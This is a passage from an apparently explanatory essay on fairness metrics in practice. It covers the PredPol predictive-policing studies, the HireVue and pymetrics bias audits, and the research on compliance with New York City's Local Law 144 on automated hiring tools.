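| 3 | 150 | 110 | A |
| 10 | 360 | 250 | A |

The patrol never visits B, and A's lead grows from 10 to 110 although crime in A and B is equal throughout. Worse, anyone who checks the forecast against the records will find it right every month.

This depends heavily on how the chief assigns patrols. If the chief split patrol time in proportion to past records, A's lead would grow by less than one crime a month, and its share of all records would move back towards half. PredPol's list of top-ranked squares is closer to the winner-takes-all rule.

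It also depends on what goes into the database. If the chief counted only residents' reports, A's lead would stay at 10 until the earlier records became too old for the forecast to use, and then disappear. This is roughly the company's defence. But if residents of B reported only 15 crimes a month, A would pull ahead by 5 a month without any feedback, and the patrol would stay in A. Reporting rates do differ between groups, though the evidence conflicts on the direction. The Markup cites federal figures in which white victims of violent crime are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, while Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites survey research in which non-white victims are less likely to do so.

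Patrols may also prevent crime. If residents of A report only 8 crimes in each month the patrol is there, A adds 18 records a month to B's 20, and the districts' totals are equal after five months.

Jabri's study suggests that real patrols have both effects. In November 2019, the city she studied changed the list of crimes used to generate its boxes. The software kept generating boxes from the old list but did not send them to officers, so she could compare boxes officers received before the change with similar boxes they never saw. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents. She concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which offences a department feeds into the software.

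### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with skewed records. They chose drug offences because health surveys can be used to estimate drug use without relying on police records. They combined a national survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland, California, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. However, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

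They ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. To simulate feedback, they then raised the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20%. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest of the city grew steadily larger than it had been without the increase.

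PredPol's supporters objected that the company does not forecast drug crime and uses crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that the argument applied to any records that cover some areas better than others. The Markup later found four places that did use PredPol to forecast drug crimes. MacDonald said the company advised against this but left the choice to the agencies.

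The simulation shows that the algorithm does not correct skewed records and that a feedback loop is possible, but not that one occurred in Oakland, since the patrols were hypothetical and the 20% was an assumption. The loop should also be weaker for burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims.

### Where the boxes fell

Independent evidence about actual forecasts came only in 2021, after reporters found PredPol's output on an unsecured server. They analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US agencies, made between February 2018 and January 2021. The published method, also from The Markup (2021), compares the census areas with the most and the fewest forecasts against each jurisdiction as a whole. These are the numbers of jurisdictions, out of 38, where a group's share of the population was higher than its overall share:

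| Residents | In the most-targeted areas | In the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

Low-income households were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. The pattern was widespread, but the median correlation between the number of forecasts for an area and the Black share of its population was only 0.16. About ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, in some cases because the forecast boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks.

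In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 forecasts over 29 months for one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. The deputy police chief said the algorithm's data included incidents in which police had made arrests at the complex, some for trespassing, as well as emergency calls. His account undercuts the claim that the data came only from victims. He called the result "bias-by-proxy", and Elgin stopped using the software. Of the 38 agencies, only Elgin expressed concern about the disparities.

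The Markup's analysis compares selection rates for neighbourhoods instead of job applicants, and it has the usual weakness of such comparisons. MacDonald replied that people in the targeted areas reported more crime, and that moving boxes elsewhere would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Testing that reply would require knowing how much crime each area really had. People also disagree about whether an extra patrol is a service or a burden, so the same disparity can be seen as neglect of white areas or harassment of Black areas.

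In a 2018 paper, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the company's algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team also designed a version that distributed patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt that version. It also did not send the paper to its police clients, and MacDonald explained that this was an independent academic study. Clients who relied on the company's statements about race data may never have learned of the estimate.

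### The Los Angeles trial

Defenders of predictive policing, unlike its critics, have a randomised experiment to support their case. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol. Each day's map was randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the effects on crime, and Brantingham and colleagues later examined the arrests. If the algorithm made policing more racially skewed than the analysts did, the racial mix of arrests should have differed between algorithm days and analyst days.

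Black people made up nearly the same share of arrests on algorithm days (40.6%) as on analyst days (41.0%), calculated from the study's counts. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly. The paper discloses that two of its three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol, but random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss for that reason.

Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326, and arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182. The authors attribute the increase to the algorithm's success in finding places with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime were about level in two divisions and lower in the third. Black people's share of arrests in the boxes rose from 49% to 56%. Chance could easily produce a change of that size once differences between divisions are taken into account, but with so few arrests the test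 could also easily miss a moderate shift.

The trial compared the algorithm with the analysts, so it does not show whether either was fair. If both sent officers to neighbourhoods that the department had always over-policed, the arrests would look the same on algorithm days and analyst days. In effect, the comparison is a fairness metric that a system can pass by copying current practice. The paper acknowledges that it gives no guidance on whether arrests themselves are biased, and the trial did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

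The design would also miss a slow feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts alternated within the same divisions, so arrests and reports from algorithm days went into records that both could use later. Any skew that built up over months would have affected both sets of maps. The trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, where victims' reports matter most. For offences that depend more on officers' discretion, the authors say pessimism may be warranted.

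Jabri instead compared what happens when officers patrol a box with what happens when they don't. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled boxes, without a comparable fall for Black people, and there were signs of more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents. Her results are compatible with the Los Angeles ones, because an algorithm may be no worse than a human analyst even if the patrols that both recommend widen racial gaps.

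### Did the forecasts work?

In Plainfield, New Jersey, the forecasts rarely matched reported crimes, although the argument about race tends to assume that they were useful. Plainfield's police department was the only one of the 38 to supply more than a day's data on which boxes officers had visited. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) excluded the 129 visited boxes, since a patrol might have deterred the crime, and checked the other 23,631 forecasts from 2018 against crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted box and shift. The success rate was below 0.5% overall and 0.1% for burglary.

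Part of the reason is that the software issued about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day, so even a perfect forecaster would have had many misses. A fairer test would compare the boxes with random ones or with an analyst's choices, and in Los Angeles the algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did. It is less clear whether this reduced crime. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised trial of another place-based model, run by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

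Plainfield also complicates the social part of the tech-washing charge. A police captain there said he doubted that officers had used the software much, "if at all". The police chief of Elgin wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers routinely questioned its forecasts. These officers did not accept the output without question. The software could still have helped a department justify itself to a city council or a court, but The Markup found no arrest that a department attributed to a forecast and no trial in which a forecast mattered.

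### One finding of bias, several demands

Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, study how people use evidence of bias. They interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about a crime prediction algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022 and no police department had deployed. Its developers had used it to look for bias in enforcement, and found that arrests rose with crime in wealthier areas but fell in poorer areas without a matching fall in crime. They took this as a sign that police favoured wealthy neighbourhoods when resources were short, and suggested allocating patrols by need.

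Some of the researchers and officials agreed that the problem was how police allocated patrols, and wanted them distributed better. One police officer denied that there was any bias to correct, and said of Black and Latino neighbourhoods that "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." Several people from community organisations disagreed. One said that police should not use the tool at all because it could not be neutral. Others wanted to collect data on police misconduct instead, or to treat crime as a result of segregation and disinvestment and spend money on repairing communities. Even some who favoured better allocation doubted the tool, and one of its developers did not want police to use it directly to assign patrols.

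Only eight participants had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm, and two were police officers, so the interviews show a range of responses but not how common each one is. They do suggest that an unfavourable metric has no fixed political effect. In Chicago, proof of bias also served as an argument for better software and more patrols, although critics of predictive policing often expect such proof to weaken a system.

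### Use and bans up to 2026

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, and sells its own software for planning patrols. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, but *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* notes that the police department's 2019–2021 plan listed "enhancing data-driven policing" first among its activities for reducing crime. NACDL (2024) was still telling the US Justice Department that these technologies make policing less reliable and more opaque.

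Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland did so in January 2021. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so it generally does not cover maps that use past burglaries to predict where crime will occur.

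The number of US police departments using place-based forecasts in 2026 is hard to determine because vendors rename and bundle their products and police do not always disclose them. In 2021, advocates in at least six cities told The Markup they had not known their police were using PredPol.

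## HireVue and pymetrics: bias audits as a selling point for hiring software

PredPol defended its software by saying that it used no data on race. HireVue and pymetrics, two American vendors of hiring software, instead used data on race and sex to test their models against the four-fifths rule, altered models that failed, and advertised the results. In 2020 each company also had outsiders audit its work, and enough of both audits is public to show what passing meant.

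### Scored interviews and scored games

HireVue records applicants as they answer set questions on a webcam. Customers can watch the recordings themselves or have software score them. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that about 20% of customers used the scoring software in early 2021. According to an audit summary from HireVue (2020), the company built its scoring models by having trained evaluators rate recorded interviews for traits such as composure, then training a machine learning model to predict their average rating. The company also sold games meant to measure cognitive ability, personality and emotional intelligence.

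pymetrics asked applicants to play twelve games adapted from psychology experiments. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company turned the results into a recommendation. First, 50 to 100 of a client's high-performing employees played the games. A model then learned to tell them apart from people in pymetrics' database who resembled the likely applicants. Applicants who played like the high performers got high scores. The software typically labelled those above the 50th percentile "Recommended" and those above the 70th "Highly Recommended".

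Both companies made fairness part of their sales pitch. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) says that it "proactively" removes bias from each of its algorithms, and that AI, unlike biased humans, can at least be corrected. It compares an AI audit to the safety tests on a new car. HireVue promised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" on its website. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue. EPIC (2021) says it objected that tools said to measure "psychological traits" and "social aptitudes" were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

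### Why vendors built products around the four-fifths rule

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, surveyed the industry from the outside. They started with 322 recruiting companies, narrowed the list to 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments, and in April 2019 searched each vendor's website for claims about bias and for evidence that the product worked. These are the totals, with the last one counted from their table of vendors:

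| What the website contained | Vendors, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Any reference to bias | 15 |
| A claim about legal compliance or adverse impact | 7 |
| An explicit mention of the four-fifths rule | 3 |
| Any information about validation | 5 |

HireVue and pymetrics were two of the three vendors that mentioned the rule. HireVue's site had no information about validation, and pymetrics offered a small case study. The survey covers only what vendors published, and some were doing more in private. Still, most of these companies evidently thought customers would want to hear about bias, and fewer thought so about validation.

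US law helps to explain this. Under the federal guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has a disparate impact. If a vendor removes the disparity, the employer no longer legally needs evidence that the test predicts anything. Employers may still want that evidence, since they presumably want good employees, but as Raghavan and colleagues point out, asking for it becomes a business decision.

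The law also gives vendors a reason to search for models with smaller disparities. Even if an employer shows that a test is valid, a plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that works about as well and has less adverse impact. Finding one used to be slow and expensive. With software that draws on dozens of features, a vendor can try many versions of a model at little cost, so failing to look might create a legal risk.

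HireVue and pymetrics used similar methods. Each company built a model, compared pass rates across groups, removed or reduced the weight of features closely correlated with race or sex, and tested again. Both said this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy.

A simpler method would be to rank applicants within each group and take the same percentage from the top of each. The US Employment Service once reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within ethnic groups, and a National Academy of Sciences study recommended continuing the practice. Congress banned it in 1991. Ranking within groups keeps the applicants in each group in the same order, while deleting features can change that order by discarding useful information. So the law encourages vendors to delete features, which may be less accurate for everyone.

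Raghavan and colleagues stress that they did not intend an exposé, and that many of these vendors exist to offer something fairer than traditional hiring. But they observe that formal definitions of fairness, which should force companies to be precise, have sometimes had "the paradoxical result of giving undue credence to vague claims".

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics paid for its audit, which a team of computer scientists at Northeastern University carried out in summer 2020. The team took several precautions. The payment went to the university as a grant, and arrived before the team delivered its findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and could publish unfavourable results, although they had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem first. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* makes the contract and budget public, along with an agreement that the lead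 auditor would not work for a competitor. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the academic paper, but the auditors say that the company did not write or alter the methods or results. They also wrote a separate report without the company.

The audit asked whether the code did what pymetrics said it did. The team had five specific questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups that the EEOC recognises?
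2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client evade the test by supplying corrupt or biased data?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
5. Do assumptions made in preparing the data undermine the test?

Under the contract, the auditors also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black women. pymetrics had wanted to explore such combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators do not recognise could expose a client to a legal dispute. The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure what they are supposed to or whether the results relate to job performance, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists.

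The audit was thorough on the questions it covered. The auditors read the source code from seven client projects, five of which pymetrics had chosen at random, and had the full data for one of the seven. They found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model past the test by inventing malicious data, but every attempt failed.

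The auditors did find weaknesses. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the fairness test and releasing a model anyway. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. Some groups also had more missing game data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median for all players. When the auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, the fairness results hardly changed.

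The test data came from earlier players who had chosen to state their race and sex, and the auditors could not directly check whether these players resembled real applicants. pymetrics said it retested models on actual applicants after release, but the audit did not cover that testing.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues write in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that they are "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the stated limits. That seems justified, but a pass depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.15 standard deviations apart. If the employer accepts the top half of applicants, the impact ratio is about 0.89. It falls to 0.84 for the top 30% and to 0.77 for the top 10%, which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. pymetrics tested its models at the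 50th and 70th percentiles. The model that the auditors studied most closely passed at cutoffs up to the 80th, which is less reassuring for a client that interviews only the top few per cent.

### The HireVue audit

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book about the dangers of algorithmic decision systems. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for early-career applicants such as recent graduates. The assessment scored applicants on eight competencies, such as adaptability and dependability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue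 built for particular clients to predict sales figures or performance reviews.

ORCAA calls its process "an extended conversation". The auditors asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the assessment could fail. They and the company then listed the concerns and agreed on steps to address them. The auditors reviewed documents about testing but did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue told them it would not release a model if the adverse impact was both large enough to matter in practice and statistically significant. It also said that if the evidence was inconclusive, it would advise customers not to reject anyone based on the scores.

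The audit's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found problems, and HireVue's response to one shows how easily a disparity can disappear from the statistics. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little to analyse. Minority candidates gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", more often than others did, so their videos were set aside more often. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap in how often the software referred each group to a human. But those candidates didn't necessarily do any better, because an algorithm now scored short answers that a person would previously have considered. To find out, HireVue would have to compare these candidates' scores and job prospects before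 and after the change.

The dispute began with HireVue's press release, which was headed with the claim that the company "leads the industry" and quoted the audit's main finding (HireVue, 2021). The release called the audited assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA's report describes it as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue said that anyone could read the report, but according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers first had to sign a legal agreement. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* says that HireVue misrepresented the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, said that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis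 into marketing.

HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to a broader audit and had not limited the auditors' access. She said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, which overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. O'Neil said she could not comment. ORCAA's report partly supports Zuloaga's account, because it says the firm encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case on the grounds that hard examples are more informative. The problem is that HireVue presented a finding about one product as a finding about its assessments in general, though the narrow scope itself does not look like an attempt to hide something.

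In the same press release, HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its new assessments. Both HireVue and ORCAA say that this change began before the audit, though a reader could easily have assumed that the audit prompted it. Zuloaga told Kahn that in most cases nonverbal data contributed only about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and about 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The feature that had attracted much of the criticism was therefore nearly useless for most jobs. HireVue learned this from its own research on prediction, and a comparison of pass rates would not have revealed it.

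### Parity without validity

Choosing candidates by coin toss would achieve parity without predicting anything. With two groups of only 50 people each, it would still fail the four-fifths rule by chance roughly a quarter of the time. But pymetrics tested its models on more than 10,000 people, and a coin toss would pass a test of that size almost every time.

pymetrics would not have released a coin toss, because it also required models to reach a minimum level of predictive performance. The difficulty is what they predicted. The models learned to distinguish a client's best employees from people outside the company, which is not the same as distinguishing good employees from bad ones. Suppose that everyone on a bank's trading desk, good or bad, is quick at number games. The model could learn to favour quick players even though speed has nothing to do with success on that desk. pymetrics said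 it studied how its recommended candidates performed after they were hired, and it gave the auditors a confidential presentation of studies that tested the games. The auditors urged the company to publish those results.

ORCAA considered validity only in a limited sense. It reports that HireVue's models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but this does not show whether those scores predict job performance.

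Narayanan writes that, as far as he is aware, vendors of these products have never opened up to independent audits of validity. That is a little too strong. In 2020 HireVue also hired Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist, to review its evidence. He concluded that the company met or exceeded industry standards, and he found no critical weaknesses. But he relied on information from HireVue, and the details in his summary are less impressive than the verdict:

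- Across 20 studies with 83,569 people, HireVue reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and outcomes at work. That would be a strong result for a hiring test. However, the company labelled the outcomes only in general terms, such as "job performance" or "turnover", and Landers says it did not describe them in enough depth.
- One study found that a retailer's sales staff sold more after the company adopted HireVue. It compared 2017 with 2019 and did not account for other changes, such as a stronger economy.
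- The human evaluators agreed with one another less than evaluators typically do in research on structured interviews, which matters because the models learn from their ratings.
- HireVue had not compared its impulse control game with any existing measure of impulse control.

Landers also found it "quite unsurprising" that the scores showed little adverse impact, since HireVue had deliberately removed it. When a vendor adjusts its model to pass an impact ratio test, the ratio it then reports shows that the adjustment worked on the test data, but it is not independent evidence that the underlying assessment is sound.

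Outsiders have rarely been able to test hiring software, but in 2021 journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster tested Retorio, a German tool that infers personality from video. According to Narayanan, the software gave much higher scores to the same video after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. He thinks the tool had probably learned superficial correlations from data with no real information about job skills.

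In a 2022 study, Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality from résumés or social media profiles. Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores as a PDF and as plain text. A score that changes with the file format cannot be a valid measure of personality. But if applicants use the two formats in the same proportions across race and sex, the tool could still have a perfect impact ratio.

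These tests do not show that HireVue's or pymetrics' products were equally unstable. In HireVue's data from 181,610 repeated assessments, the first and second scores had an average correlation of 0.72, which Landers judged acceptable. But a stable tool is not necessarily valid, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Compared with human recruiters

The vendors' best reply is that conventional hiring is also biased and hardly anyone measures that bias. Frida Polli, the head of pymetrics, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a minimum standard and that "most common hiring practices" failed it. HireVue made a similar point, while acknowledging broader questions about fairness. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company also argues that people cannot judge 1,000 interviews consistently but algorithms can.

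Good evidence supports the first half of this reply. Brookings cites a review of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. It also notes that employers have long used cognitive ability tests despite large racial disparities in the results. ORCAA makes the related point that an auditor can at least compare HireVue's models with documented procedures, but has nothing comparable to inspect when a manager relies on gut feeling.

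That is a reason to test software and human recruiters by the same standard, including on validity, but it does not show that the software chooses better employees. HireVue's interview models learned from trained people who scored answers to standard questions, so an employer could also consider having trained people score the interviews directly. Brookings says that nobody has systematically studied the effects of hiring algorithms in practice, because the systems are proprietary. A flaw in a popular product can also affect many thousands of people at many companies, whereas a biased manager affects the applicants to one team.

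The auditors defend their work differently, by pointing out that most companies avoid audits. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often turn her down because a company that learns of a problem it can't fix loses "plausible deniability". Attacking the few companies that volunteer may discourage others. Wilson and colleagues hoped that their audit would encourage other companies to let outsiders in, and ORCAA gave HireVue credit for choosing an audit that no law required.

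That argument is a better defence of narrow audits than of broad claims about them. Without agreed standards, a customer told that a product has "passed an audit" cannot know whether someone tried to break the code or held a series of conversations. Brookings suggests that under clear standards the HireVue exercise might count as a case study rather than an audit. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a certification course for auditors, says that neither company's report is an audit. Brookings also points out that the more thorough of the two came from academics with other income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depends on such clients. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but auditors who rely on clients for their income have a clear incentive to be less thorough.

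Audits have since become more common, partly because New York City began requiring them for some hiring tools. Harver, one of three vendors in the 2019 survey whose websites did not mention bias, had a bias audit by July 2025, according to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025).

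## New York City's Local Law 144: what happened when a bias audit became mandatory

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits and could negotiate what the auditors would look at. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had less choice, at least on paper, because Local Law 144 forbids them to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

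### What the law asks for

An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties:

1. It must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
2. It must post a summary of the results on its website.
3. It must tell candidates in New York City that a tool will assess them, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool looks at.

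If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the sample median. In both cases the auditor also reports the impact ratios. The city requires these results for combined groups such as Black women, which the pymetrics auditors had agreed not to test in the company's voluntary audit.

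The law sets no passing threshold. Under it, an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. Local Law 144 doesn't require any test of validity, and it doesn't cover age or disability. Candidates may ask for a different assessment, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example as an accommodation for a disability.

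The scoring rate also ignores the cutoff an employer actually uses. An employer that interviews only the top 10% of applicants still reports the share of each group that scored in the top half. With the two bell curves used earlier to illustrate the pymetrics audit, that employer would publish a ratio of 0.89, although the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.77.

The law requires employers to publish some ratios, whatever their values, but news coverage gave a different impression. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes reports from the summer of 2023 saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

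### Who has to comply

The city council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces it. The department proposed rules in September 2022, revised them in December after a public hearing, and changed them again after a second hearing in January (CIO Dive). The original proposal would have required audits of most automated hiring tools, but the final version limited the scope, according to NYSSCPA (2024), an accountants' society.

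Under the final rules, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of these things with its output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement.

Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one has to audit it. An employer that says it gives the software's score and the interview equal weight is exempt from the audit, and an applicant has no way to check. A tool can be covered without entirely replacing human decisions, for instance if its score counts for more than any other factor. Some employers seem to read the rules more narrowly. Ben Fichter, whose firm conducts these audits, told a reporter that many employers say their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" and so isn't covered.

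*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, uses public comments on the drafts and interviews with auditors to study how the rules took shape. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the paper, industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age. Auditors told Groves's team they had serious trouble getting the data they needed. The law makes this worse by placing every duty on employers, who mostly lease their tools from the vendors that control the models and training data. The auditors also worried that vague wording would let bad actors cherry-pick.

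One possible benefit of the narrow definition is that employers can escape the law by giving the software less influence, though they can also escape it by only claiming to do so.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audit results. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each site, clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and often found nothing. Cornell's careers office supplied most of the list of employers, so the list leans towards professional jobs.

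| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices to candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs listed | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York City jobs listed | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. One posted an audit along with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

The researchers say nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of these employers without a published audit were breaking the law. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the rule applies. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, including innocent ones, such as having no automated tool or sending the notice by email, and less innocent ones, such as commissioning an audit and then deciding that publishing it was too risky. When the team wrote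 to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that the students found were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors had told Groves's team that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that, before their study began, took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not find out why.

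An employer with a bad audit result has a clear reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and employers have been unlikely to have to pay it. A federal discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help the plaintiff. No federal rule protects employers that publish such figures under a local law. If employers respond to these incentives, the public sees mainly the good ratios, and the tools look fairer than they are even though every published number is correct.

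### What 116 audits contained

The city keeps no central register of audits published under the law, so Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours over 18 months trying to find them all. They searched careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines, and compared lists with other researchers. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team began archiving copies. One report still disappeared before anyone had saved it properly.

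By early November 2024 the team had 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, including some software vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one position or set of positions. The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry survey, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has filed complaints about hiring software, but the team has published its data and code, so anyone can check the counts.

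| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| No job or position identified | 62% |

The 53% and the nine low ratios out of 386 measure different things. Wright's team counted individual ratios, about 30 in each of the 13 distinct reports it analysed. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate of nine in 386, roughly half of all reports would contain at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. Many of these groups are small, so some low ratios are probably due to chance.

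An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of the ratios above 1 came from HireVue audits by DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes meant that the comparison group didn't have the highest rate. The rules also allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the Cornell study, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

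The ratios for two HackerRank tools, one of which detects plagiarism, can be misread in another way. If a plagiarism detector flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, the first group gets a ratio of 1.0 and the second gets 0.5. A reader who takes "selected" to mean "successful" would conclude that the tool favours the group it flags more often. Gerchick and colleagues excluded both tools from their analysis of the ratios.

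### Whose data, and from where

Auditors can combine data from many employers that use the same tool, and this can hide what happens at any one of them. Suppose a small firm's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. A large firm uses the same tool with a different cutoff and selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, so both firms can publish a ratio of 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues write that an employer could in theory rely on an audit with little or no data from its own applicants, and that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer.

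The researchers suspect something like this happened with HireVue. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain some of the same results, down to the number of applicants. They call these "silent duplicates" because the reports do not mention the overlap. Pooling is legal and may well explain the overlap, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably assume the numbers are JetBlue's own.

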